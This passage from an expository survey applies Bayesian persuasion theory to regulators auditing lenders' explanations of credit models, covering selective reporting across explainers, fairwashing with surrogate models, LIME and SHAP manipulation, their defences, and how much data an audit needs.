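Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same if the developer can conceal a result but not fake it, as long as the auditor knows which test the developer ran. The auditor then treats silence as bad news, for the same reasons that drive unraveling. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds that the sender can know the truth beforehand, provided that it applies one public rule to a large population, as a school does when it grades students. This would cover a vendor whose explanation tool serves all 100 lenders, but not a lender that examines its own model and then chooses a tool.

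A rational auditor with this prior and pass mark will approve at most 60 models on average, however the lenders choose their explanations. This follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that the sender does at least as well in their model as in any other communication game, including the disclosure and cheap-talk games discussed above. A credulous auditor might approve more.

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) applies persuasion theory to the explanations a lender gives its applicants. In the paper, the lender keeps its scoring rule secret and recommends actions, such as paying off debt, to applicants who want a better score. The applicant is the receiver, and the unknown is the scoring rule rather than whether the model complies with the law. Harris and colleagues find that neither side is worse off on average when the lender uses the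 best recommendations that applicants are willing to follow. That result does not cover a regulator, whose interests may be directly opposed to the lender's.

### When the developer is only partly bound

A lender might agree to a method and then sometimes interfere with the report. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* with a probability χ that the report follows the announced method. Otherwise the sender sees the truth and sends any message it likes, and the receiver cannot tell which has happened.

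In the audit, a lender that can interfere always sends a clean report. A bad model therefore gets one with probability χq + (1 − χ), where q is again the announced method's rate of missed violations. For the auditor to approve, this probability can be at most 3/7, so

q ≤ 1 − 4/(7χ).

If lenders interfere with one report in five (χ = 0.8), they can still win 60 approvals by announcing a stricter method that misses 2/7 of the violations instead of 3/7. At χ = 4/7, the announced method has to be perfect. Below that, no method is good enough. At χ = 0.5, a clean report from a perfect official method leaves the auditor's belief at 0.46, so the auditor approves nobody. Approvals drop from 60 to 0 when credibility falls just below 4/7, an example of what Lipnowski and colleagues call a collapse of trust. The 30 lenders with good models also lose their approvals, so they have reason to support controls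 on tampering.

The stricter official method doesn't help this auditor, because tampering brings the total share of missed violations back up to 3/7. A receiver with more than two options can gain from weaker credibility. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a firm uses a central bank report, which the government may influence, to choose between a large investment, a small one and none. When the bank is fully independent, the government asks it for a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. When the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the government has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. An auditor that can grant full approval, provisional approval or none might benefit in the same way, but relying on this would be risky, because the reports in the example become uninformative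 as soon as credibility falls below two-thirds.

An auditor can catch some tampering by counting. If a vendor's method should clear about 60 of 100 models but the vendor submits 80 clean reports, the excess suggests tampering. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) consider tampering that leaves these totals unchanged, such as swapping a clean report with a flagged one. They show that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth cannot profit from it. A vendor paid the same for every approval therefore has no reason to swap reports, but a lender that earns more from its discriminatory models would want to give those models the clean reports.

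*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects responded to commitment in the directions the theory predicts. But some senders paid too little attention to how binding their commitment was, and communicated too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not.

### Choosing after the results are in

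So far the lender has chosen a method before knowing the result. It gains a different advantage if it can run several methods and submit the result it likes best.

Suppose that each explainer clears a compliant model with probability 0.9 and a non-compliant one with probability 0.2. If the lender runs one explainer and reports the result, a clean report raises the auditor's belief from 0.30 to

0.3·0.9 / (0.3·0.9 + 0.7·0.2) = 0.27/0.41 = 0.66,

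and the auditor approves. Now suppose that the lender privately runs five explainers whose errors are independent, and submits a clean report if it gets at least one. A bad model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so it produces a clean report 67% of the time. A compliant model almost always does. The belief after a clean report is then only

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7·0.67) = 0.39,

and an auditor who knows about the five tries should refuse.

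| Explainers run | Bad models with a clean report | Belief after a clean report | Models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.66 | 41% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.54 | 55% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.47 | 0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.39 | 0% | 70.0% |

A second try helps the lenders but hurts the auditor, and a third leaves both worse off. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, reach a similar conclusion about researchers who want an evaluator to accept a treatment. They find that being able to manipulate evidence can hurt the researcher once the evaluator takes this into account, and that strict procedures preventing manipulation would sometimes benefit both sides. They also find that selective reporting in particular hurts the evaluator when accepting a bad treatment would do enough harm.

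The zeros in the table assume an auditor who correctly discounts a clean report. One who takes it at face value would approve 77% of the models after five tries, including 47 of the 70 bad ones. Real receivers seem to fall in between, as they did in the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues. Another experiment, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, let researchers manipulate which subjects entered a sample. The researchers always benefited, although the theory predicted that manipulation would sometimes hurt them.

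Treating the explainers as independent is a simplification, because two that query the same model on similar data may miss the same things. If all five always agreed, trying five would be no better than trying one, and the belief would stay at 0.66. The more often explainers disagree, the more a lender gains by trying several and choosing among them. The next section covers the evidence on how often real explainers disagree.

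Even an auditor who knows the exact number of tries may not be safe. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who repeats an experiment and discloses a single outcome. It shows that a suitably chosen experiment can restore the full persuasion result. Suppose that in the audit, each run of an explainer clears every compliant model and has a 10.6% chance of clearing a bad one. The best of five runs then clears 3/7 of the bad models, and the lenders again get 60 approvals, although they have to start with a stricter explainer because the auditor allows for selection.

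More often the auditor won't know how many tries the developer made. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who runs one test in public and can then run more in private, showing only the results it likes. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing them all. If the receiver doesn't know the maximum, the outcome depends on whether the sender would want another test after the first.

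In the 30/60 audit, the lenders can still get their 60 approvals in some equilibrium even if they can retest in private. A clean report already wins approval, and the method flags only non-compliant models, which no honest test could clear. This would be different if the auditor could also grant provisional approval. A lender with provisional approval would want to retest in private and submit the result only if it was good. Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver is uncertain enough about the number of hidden tests, this temptation can leave the sender worse off in every equilibrium than if it could promise not to retest. Lenders using the noisy explainers in the table face the same temptation, since a lender with a flagged model loses nothing by trying another explainer.

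An uncertain auditor can also respond by assuming the worst. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues show that if there is no limit on the number of possible hidden tests, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver draws the most damaging conclusion that the disclosed evidence allows. The sender's best reply is a first test that reveals the truth. This is only one possible equilibrium, and it requires an auditor who is willing to stick to the worst-case conclusion.

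### Who should choose, and when

Selection misleads the auditor by hiding results, so an obvious remedy is to make lenders report every run. Suppose the auditor sees all five results from the example. Its belief that the model is compliant is 0.96 if four are clean and 0.38 if three are, so it approves models with at least four clean results. It then approves 92% of compliant models and fewer than 1% of the others, and decides correctly 97% of the time. The same five runs were useless to the auditor when the lender reported only the best one. The improvement again depends on independent errors and would be smaller if the explainers tended to miss the same violations.

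Registration in advance is the usual way to enforce this in medicine. The lender would file the explainer, its settings, the data and the number of runs, and later submit every result. The filing must be simple enough to check. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Information Design* that a sender's best disclosure rule can be very strange. In one of their examples, a school maximises its payoff by giving an A to students with averages above 77.5 and also to those below 2.5. They prove that when only the average quality behind each message matters, a sender restricted to simple bands can always get at least half of its best possible payoff. A regulator can therefore insist on simple rules without removing all of a developer's reason to take part.

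Registration is a weaker safeguard for explanations than for drugs. A company cannot easily rehearse a clinical trial, but a lender can run five explainers on a finished model and then register one that shows no problem. The auditor would see a registered method with a single reported run, but the auditor's belief should still be 0.39. Preventing this would require the lender to register before it trains the final model, or the auditor to supply data that the lender has not seen.

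Compliance is another problem. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US authorities in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for only 40.9% of these trials. Farina and colleagues doubt that a direct ban on selection is enforceable, because selection is so hard to detect. If the auditor, or someone working for it, runs the explainer on the submitted model, the auditor doesn't have to trust the lender's count of the runs.

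Even if registration worked perfectly, the lender would keep the advantage it had at the start of this section. It could follow every rule by registering the method with q = 3/7, running it once and reporting the result honestly, and the auditor would still do no better than by refusing everyone. The auditor should therefore choose the method itself, or at least be able to reject the one the lender registers. Its interests point toward an explanation that separates good models from bad as sharply as possible. Even the single noisy explainer in the table, which leads to correct decisions 83% of the time, serves the auditor better than the method the lenders would pick.

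### Is a fixed method easier to game?

The main objection is that a developer who knows the test can build its model to pass. The persuasion model leaves this out because it fixes the share of compliant models at 30%, whatever the method. Announcing the method could lower that share or make bad models harder to catch.

Kamenica describes the economist Edward Lazear's model of speed traps, which helps show when predictability is a mistake. Suppose that 20 police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, the fine for speeding is $100, and speeding is worth $30 a mile to a driver. If the police choose which miles to watch at random every day, the expected fine is $20 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If the police always watch the same 20 miles, drivers slow down on those and speed on the other 80. The police do best by announcing a stretch of 66 miles and patrolling it at random.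 The expected fine there is just over $30 a mile, so drivers obey the limit on all 66. If the fine were $200, the police would do best by patrolling the whole road at random, because the expected fine would be $40 a mile and nobody would speed.

An auditor with few staff and weak penalties is in a similar position to the police with the $100 fine. It should say what it will examine, so that lenders have a reason to fix those things, but keep the exact checks unpredictable. Registration is compatible with this. The lender must not choose among results, and the auditor can prevent that while still drawing the applicants and random seeds itself after the lender hands over the model.

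The explainer numbers give a rough estimate of how much gaming it takes to defeat a fixed method. With a single registered run, a clean report justifies approval as long as bad models pass no more than 38.6% of the time, since 0.27/(0.27 + 0.7·0.386) is 0.5. Gaming would have to nearly double the original 20% pass rate before the audit failed. A lender that can secretly choose among three explainers gets 49% of bad models through without gaming any of them, so a fixed method is safer against a developer that only picks the most favorable explainer. It is much less safe against one that designs its model to pass the test. The biased models that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME and SHAP could push the pass rate far above 38.6%, and if LIME or SHAP were registered in advance, their builders would know which one to prepare for.

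## How can an explanation look innocent when the model is not?

Explainers often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, even when nobody has tampered with the model or the report. Bordt and colleagues (2022) applied four explainers to one model's prediction about one person. The model used 12 facts from US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. According to one version of SHAP, the first fact on the list contributed strongly. DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse a prediction, gave the most weight to the ninth.

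Broader comparisons also find that explanation methods disagree. *Position* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found frequent contradictions between LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on four real-world datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods that found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods many people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

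The lender in the earlier example ran five explainers and submitted a clean report if it got at least one. That calculation assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that half the time the five share a blind spot and all give the same answer, and that the other half of the time their errors are independent. A bad model then gets a clean report with probability ½·0.20 + ½·0.67 = 0.44, and a compliant model with probability 0.95. The auditor's belief after a clean report is

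0.3·0.95 / (0.3·0.95 + 0.7·0.44) = 0.48,

so it should still refuse. The one-half is only a guess, because rank correlations measure whether explainers order features alike, and two explainers can do that badly while still missing the same violations.

### Accurate explanations that differ

A lender has even more choice if it explains refusals with *counterfactuals*, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. Using a common type of black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every applicant in the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a provider with several to choose from can often avoid those that mention a sensitive attribute.

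The lender also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could still differ, even when both made the same prediction for a patient. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, though both models had made the same decision about the applicant. A lender with two equally accurate models could therefore deploy the one whose explanations look better, and an auditor would struggle to object.

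Settings and randomness can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands. With three or five bands, SHAP's ranking of features changed slightly more than it did between reruns. LIME's ranking changed more between reruns than it did with the bands, and its results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. A lender that reruns an explainer until it likes the result therefore has more varied explanations to choose from with LIME.

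Some of this disagreement is less damning than it looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of the methods compute different quantities and should be expected to disagree. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their reference points, and then measuring each method's sampling error. It counts only the differences that remain as real disagreement. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, and reply that this supports their argument. A lender that can choose which quantity to report has as much discretion as one that can choose among conflicting measurements of the same quantity. The checks would still help an auditor, because no one could carry them out until the lender stated its reference point and settings.

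Sanity checks can exclude an explanation method that ignores the model, but they cannot rank two reasonable methods. No further test can pick the right explanation from those that remain, because a complicated black box generally has no single true reason for its decision. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, where an analyst groups data without a correct grouping to check against.

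A plausible explanation also doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on a breast cancer dataset, reaching 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on the same data with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

### Explanations that name the wrong feature

Even when no single explanation is the right one, an explanation can be clearly wrong. Slack and colleagues showed this with models that decided real cases entirely or almost entirely on one sensitive feature, either race or gender. Any explanation of those decisions that ranks another feature first is wrong. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation did not rank the sensitive feature first.

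| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP, simplest variant | SHAP, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 Florida defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The models that fooled LIME made the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased rule they were hiding. Those that fooled SHAP matched the rule on only 75% to 91% of cases, so a lender using one would not have made all the decisions it wanted. Models designed to fool LIME also failed against SHAP. Keeping the choice of explainer secret therefore gives an auditor some protection, though models designed to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too.

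*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2020 COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. It mostly used the original code, so the replication confirms the calculation more than it extends the finding.

The rule behind each model gave the favourable result to everyone in one group and nobody in the other. An auditor who sorted the decisions by race or gender would have noticed at once, without any explanation. A real lender's model would more likely give race a small weight or use a proxy, and the experiments don't measure how well LIME and SHAP would reveal that. They do show that a clean report from either method is weak evidence, since both missed the most blatant discrimination possible. Researchers built all of these models for the experiments, so the results don't show how many companies do anything similar.

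### Stand-ins that look fairer

A lender might give the auditor a simple model, such as a short list of rules, and say that it approximates the real one, rather than explain each decision separately. The usual measure of the simple model's quality is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two models reach the same decision. High fidelity is little evidence that the real model is fair.

Suppose the lender that approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants has 500 of each, so it approves 300 white applicants and 200 Black applicants. A stand-in that approves 250 of each has no gap in approval rates, yet it can match the real model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 90%. If only 200 of the 1,000 applicants are Black, a stand-in can close the gap by approving 40 more of them, with a fidelity of 96%.

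In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues found such stand-ins for models trained on real data. On US census records, the real model had a demographic parity gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The stand-in had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. When they ran a separate auditing tool on both models, sex was the second most important feature in the real one and the least important in the stand-in. The result was weaker on criminal records from Florida, where the gap fell from 17 points to 8 but fidelity was only 74.8%.

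They also looked for stand-ins that would justify individual decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, they found a simple local model that reached the same decision and showed no gap among similar people. A company answering complaints one at a time could therefore have given each of these women an explanation that looked fair.

In the 2019 experiments, the stand-ins matched the real model slightly less well on new cases than on those for which the researchers had chosen them, so an auditor might have exposed a misleading stand-in by testing it on new applicants. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four kinds of black-box model and four datasets. They looked for stand-ins at least 50% less unfair than the real model, on four measures of fairness.

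| Dataset | Demographic parity gap of the real models | Fidelity of the fairer stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (US census) | 16–17 points | over 92% |
| Bank Marketing (Portugal) | 9–10 points | over 96% |
| COMPAS (Florida defendants) | 24–28 points | over 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwan) | 2–3 points | over 90% |

The Default Credit result matters least, because halving a gap of 2 or 3 points hides very little. On COMPAS, an honest stand-in of the same simple type would not have matched the real model much better, although the figure may look low enough to make an auditor suspicious.

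The stand-ins did about as well on fresh cases as on the original ones, so most would have passed the test. They also closely matched other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of census cases agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. A lender could therefore keep using an old stand-in after updating its model, and the auditor would not see a drop in fidelity large enough to reveal it.

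Comparing fidelity between groups is a better but imperfect check. In the example with 200 Black applicants, the stand-in matches the real model on every white applicant but on only 80% of Black applicants, a gap that should raise questions. In the example with 500 applicants from each group, the stand-in can match on 90% of both groups, so the comparison shows no gap. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* reports that some difference between groups is inevitable whenever a stand-in is imperfect, and that detection methods cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

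Aïvodji and colleagues therefore propose measuring the risk in advance. The auditor sets a minimum fidelity and searches for the fairest and least fair stand-ins that reach it. The lender has room to mislead if the fairest stand-in has a much smaller gap than the real model, and very little room if all of them have about the same gap as the real model. The range was wider on the census data than on COMPAS. An auditor needs the real model's decisions by group to make this comparison, and could use them to calculate the gap directly. The measurement is therefore more useful to a regulator deciding whether to accept stand-ins as evidence from a whole class of lenders.

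### Artificial inputs and borrowed data

LIME and SHAP can be exploited because both query the model on made-up records. LIME alters each feature of a record separately, and SHAP fills in features from other records, so either can produce combinations that never occur. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a very large house with a very low price. The title refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions when they detected an official test.

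A lender makes no money from imaginary applicants, so it loses nothing if its model treats them differently from real ones. Even an honest developer has little reason to make a model behave sensibly on such inputs.

The other weakness is that the auditor may rely on the developer for data. SHAP needs a reference population, and a lender may offer only a sample of its records, citing privacy. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) found that a company that picks the sample can cut the credit SHAP gives to a sensitive feature by a median of about 90% on two datasets and 50% on two others, while the audit's statistical tests consistently fail to detect the manipulation. The auditor in this scenario runs SHAP itself and already knows the gap in outcomes, but it doesn't learn how much the model relies directly on the sensitive feature.

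### How well the defences work

One defence is to make the artificial inputs more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the usual altered copies with records from generators that learn how features are related, such as that large houses usually have high prices. They tested LIME and SHAP on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues, and made the test harder by giving the simulated deceivers the improved generators too. Both methods became more robust, but IME, a slower method that also estimates Shapley values, was the most robust without any changes. The generators have to learn from data, so an auditor who gets that data from the lender still relies on the lender.

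A newer explainer did much better than SHAP in one such test. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), SHAP ranked race first in only 4% of its explanations of a manipulated model, and an irrelevant feature first in 87%. The new explainer ranked race first in 90.5%. The test used a known kind of deception and doesn't show how the new explainer would fare against a developer who had prepared for it.

An auditor can also try to detect the manipulation itself. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a test that compares the model's answer on each artificial input with its answers on the most similar real cases the auditor has collected. The test flags the model if these answers differ much more often than answers on similar real cases differ from each other. On the same three datasets, it flagged every manipulated model and raised no false alarms.

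That perfect record depended on where they set the detection threshold. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 would have worked. For LIME, it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. One unmanipulated COMPAS model scored 0.11, while the manipulated models on the crime data scored 0.12, and each of these scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01 over ten trials. A threshold of 0.10 would have flagged the unmanipulated model, and a threshold of 0.13 would have missed the manipulated ones. Carmichael and Scheirer could see all the scores when they reported the range that worked, but a real auditor has to choose a threshold beforehand.

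Their method can also repair an explanation by replacing the suspicious inputs with new ones. This usually returned the hidden feature to first place. In one LIME test on the crime data it did not, although the method still raised an alarm.

Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that collecting realistic data and running the many queries that explainers need can both be expensive. They did not test a developer who manipulates only some of the time, and they cite other work in which infrequent manipulation was hard to detect. They also note that an alarm does not prove discrimination, because a company may treat unusual queries differently to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying its model.

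Instead of relying on a sample picked by the lender, the auditor can draw its own from the full records. This would remove the opportunity that Laberge and colleagues identified, although they did not test it as a remedy. The auditor still has to choose the reference population carefully. Bordt and colleagues give a simple example in which changing it from one group to everyone moved almost all of the credit from one feature to another. An auditor who compares women only with other women will see no credit given to sex, because it never varies within the sample. Using one published reference population for all lenders would at least make their reports comparable.

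Choosing the reference data does not protect an auditor against models like those of Slack and colleagues. They varied the reference data after building their models, as an auditor might, and the deception worked just as well, or even better when they set every reference value to zero. Changing LIME's settings, including how quickly the weight on distant copies fades, made no difference either.

Chauhan and colleagues combined the two explainers in a method called SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped that a model that fools one explainer would not completely fool the other. They tested SHLIME on COMPAS against models that varied in how well they recognised artificial inputs. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until recognition was fairly reliable (an F1 score of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect), then declined gradually. LIME alone fails more abruptly,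 and SHAP alone starts to fail earlier.

The evidence for SHLIME is thin. Chauhan and colleagues say that they did not build a model specifically to defeat it, so they could not compare it fairly with LIME and SHAP. They also did not check whether it explains ordinary models as well as LIME and SHAP do. Because SHLIME multiplies the two methods' scores, a feature that scores zero on either one also scores zero overall. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the deception changed the LIME score for race from −0.42 to 0.0, so the combined score would have been zero whatever the SHAP score was.

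Most of these defences have been assessed only by the people who proposed them. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, found that there is no established standard for evaluating them and that researchers often choose measures that confirm the improvement they claim. An auditor therefore has to allow for selective evidence in this research, much as in a lender's report. Tests are most informative when the deceiver knows the defence and can respond to it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja came closest to this by giving both sides the same generators.

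## Can an auditor check explanations by querying the model?

An auditor that cannot run the explainer may still have many of the lender's decisions and the explanations sent with them. A regulator could demand these records, and refused applicants could pool their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions and explanations an auditor needs to tell whether the explanations fit the model.

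### What it means for an explanation to fit

In their framework, an explanation consists of a region of similar cases and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that its model refuses people who earn under $30,000 and owe more than 40% of their income. The region is everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is "refuse". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who devised LIME, call such explanations *anchors*. LIME roughly fits the framework too, with its weighted sum as the rule and the applicant's neighbourhood as the region.

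Three quantities describe a set of such explanations:

- The *local loss* of one explanation is the share of cases in its region on which the rule and the model disagree. If the model approves 5 of every 100 applicants in the region above, the local loss is 5%.
- The *explainability loss* is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss at or above some threshold γ, such as 10%. The auditor picks the threshold.
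- The *locality*, λ, is the share of all cases that fall inside the smallest region.

A lender could bring the local loss to zero by drawing each region around a single applicant, but the explanation would then give no information beyond the decision. A low loss over a large region is only a minimum requirement, because a rule based on postcode can match the model perfectly and still hide that postcode is a proxy for race.

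The auditor must estimate the explainability loss from a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation. It cannot make up its own applicants.

### How much data the check needs

An auditor can test a rule only on cases that fall inside its region. If the region above covers 2% of applicants, a sample of 5,000 decisions will contain about 100 of them, enough to distinguish a local loss of 5% from one of 20%. If the region covers one applicant in 20,000, there is a 78% chance that the same sample contains nobody else from it. The auditor would then have no cases to compare the explanation with and could not detect even one that was entirely made up.

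Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turned this intuition into a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of two errors that the auditor will tolerate, one in the threshold (ε₁) and one in the final estimate (ε₂). For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of anchors that defeats it if the sample is no larger than

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. "Defeats" means that the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. For small ε the requirement grows roughly as 1/λ, so halving the regions about doubles the data. The proof covers nearly any data in which at least one feature, such as exact income, hardly ever repeats.

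They also describe an auditor that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses one part to check the explanations in the other. This bound also grows as 1/λ, which makes locality the main thing that determines whether an audit of this kind is feasible.

Neither formula accurately predicts how many cases an auditor needs. For regions that cover 2% of applicants, with γ at 10% and ε₁ at 0.2, the second term of the upper bound alone is 125,000, although a few thousand cases would often be enough. Worst-case guarantees can be far more cautious than that. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which concerns computing explanations rather than auditing them, the guarantee for US census data requires about 10¹¹ samples, when about 1,000 are enough in practice. The lower bound, by contrast, is too low. Its constants are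 so small that, with tolerances of 0.01 and regions holding one case in 20,000, it rules out only samples of at most a few hundred cases.

An auditor also needs less data if it estimates only the average local loss. Each of n cases might fall in the region of any other, so a sample contains about n²λ usable comparisons. If each region contains one in 20,000 cases, a sample of 1,500 gives about 112 comparisons. By this rough calculation, the auditor could estimate the average to within about 9 percentage points and would catch a lender that invented all of its explanations. It would probably miss a lender that explained 95% of its decisions accurately and lied about the other 5%, because the average would hardly change. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose a threshold instead of an average because an average does not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

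### An example in which accurate explanations cover almost nobody

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a constructed example to show how small the regions can be. Each case has d features, which place it on one of three spheres with the same centre, and each sphere holds a third of the cases. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. The explanation must consist of a ball around the case and a linear rule, which amounts to a flat cut through the ball.

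The spheres are extremely close together. With 10 features, the outer radius exceeds the middle one by about 3 millionths. A flat cut can separate approvals from refusals only in a ball small enough that the curved surfaces are almost flat, and such a ball contains hardly any cases. For a case on the outer sphere, the explanation must either be wrong on at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data.

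| Features | Largest share of cases that an accurate explanation can cover |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

With 20 features, an auditor might never see a second case in the same region, because no lender has 1.2 billion applicants. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the spacing of the spheres to make linear explanations fail, and a credit model may have much gentler boundaries. They did not measure how local explanations are for real models. For images, they offer only a plausibility argument that a map of the pixels that mattered in one photograph is unlikely to predict decisions about another. They accept that anchors can be auditable for tabular data with few features, which many credit models use.

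The bounds also assume that the auditor doesn't choose its cases. An auditor that can submit its own cases to the model can test many in any region, however small. But those applicants would be imaginary, and Slack and colleagues showed that a model can treat imaginary applicants differently from real ones.

### SHAP has no region to check

SHAP falls outside this framework because it only assigns credit to each feature, without giving a rule for predicting the model's output or a region where that rule applies. For example, it is unclear what a SHAP value of 0.4 for one person's income predicts about anyone else.

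Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether an explanation of one applicant's score helps an auditor predict the model's scores for other people. They consider every model that the auditor thinks possible and that gives the applicant the observed score. An explanation is *informative* if it rules out some pattern of scores for other people that these models allow. They proved that SHAP values rule out no such pattern if the model might be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A developer can build a tree deep enough to isolate any finite number of other applicants in tiny regions and give them any scores, without changing those SHAP values. The result also holds if the auditor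 pools any number of SHAP explanations.

SHAP becomes informative once the auditor knows that the tree has limited depth. Two kinds of explanation are informative even for complicated models: an anchor without exceptions, and a counterfactual that is the closest case with the opposite decision. From either one, the auditor can infer the model's decision for a whole region of cases. In practice, though, counterfactual software searches for a nearby case and doesn't guarantee that it is the closest.

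Günther and colleagues apply a demanding standard by asking what an explanation rules out for certain. A SHAP chart might still make some models less likely without ruling them out, a question they leave to future work. Certainty matters more when the lender is an adversary, because an adversary can search for a model that is unlikely but not ruled out.

### When explanations save queries

Explanations may save an auditor a lot of work if it can rely on them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor that wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as sex. The auditor chooses the queries, and the developer truthfully answers each with a decision and an explanation.

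Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in sex and look for a pair that receives different decisions. If 1% of pairs receive different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. How much explanations improve on this depends on their type and on the model.

For a linear model, one applicant's closest counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses sex. The smallest change that reverses the decision is perpendicular to the model's boundary, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If that change leaves sex the same, the weight on sex is zero.

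Anchors may not help the auditor. A truthful anchor may cover only applicants who are further from the boundary than the one in question, in which case it gives the auditor no information about where the boundary lies. More typical anchors did help in an experiment on US census data, where the auditor identified a linear model with fewer than half as many queries as it needed without anchors.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used an applicant's path through the tree as the explanation. The auditor keeps submitting applicants who will take new paths until a path includes the feature. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs for trees of several depths.

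| Data | Feature | With paths | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | Sex | 9–11 | 160–299 |
| Credit card default | Sex | 17–54 | 176–905 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 2 | 9–17 |

All of these trees used the feature. To confirm that a tree doesn't use it, the auditor may have to explore the whole tree, and the largest in the experiment had 4,196 nodes. The reduction in queries also depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear or a tree. Similarly, Günther and colleagues found that SHAP became informative only when the auditor knew that the model was simple.

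The bigger assumption is that the developer answers queries truthfully. If it answers them all using a model other than the one being audited, this audit fails, just as LIME and SHAP do. Yadav and colleagues therefore suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. A later section covers this and other remedies for altered answers.

A lender might instead give true decisions and false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already holds some of the decisions. The one-query audit then fails against a simple lie. The lender names a case that leaves sex unchanged and that the model does decide the other way, then falsely claims that it is the closest such case. The auditor can confirm the decision with one more query, but confirming that no closer case exists can be computationally hard.

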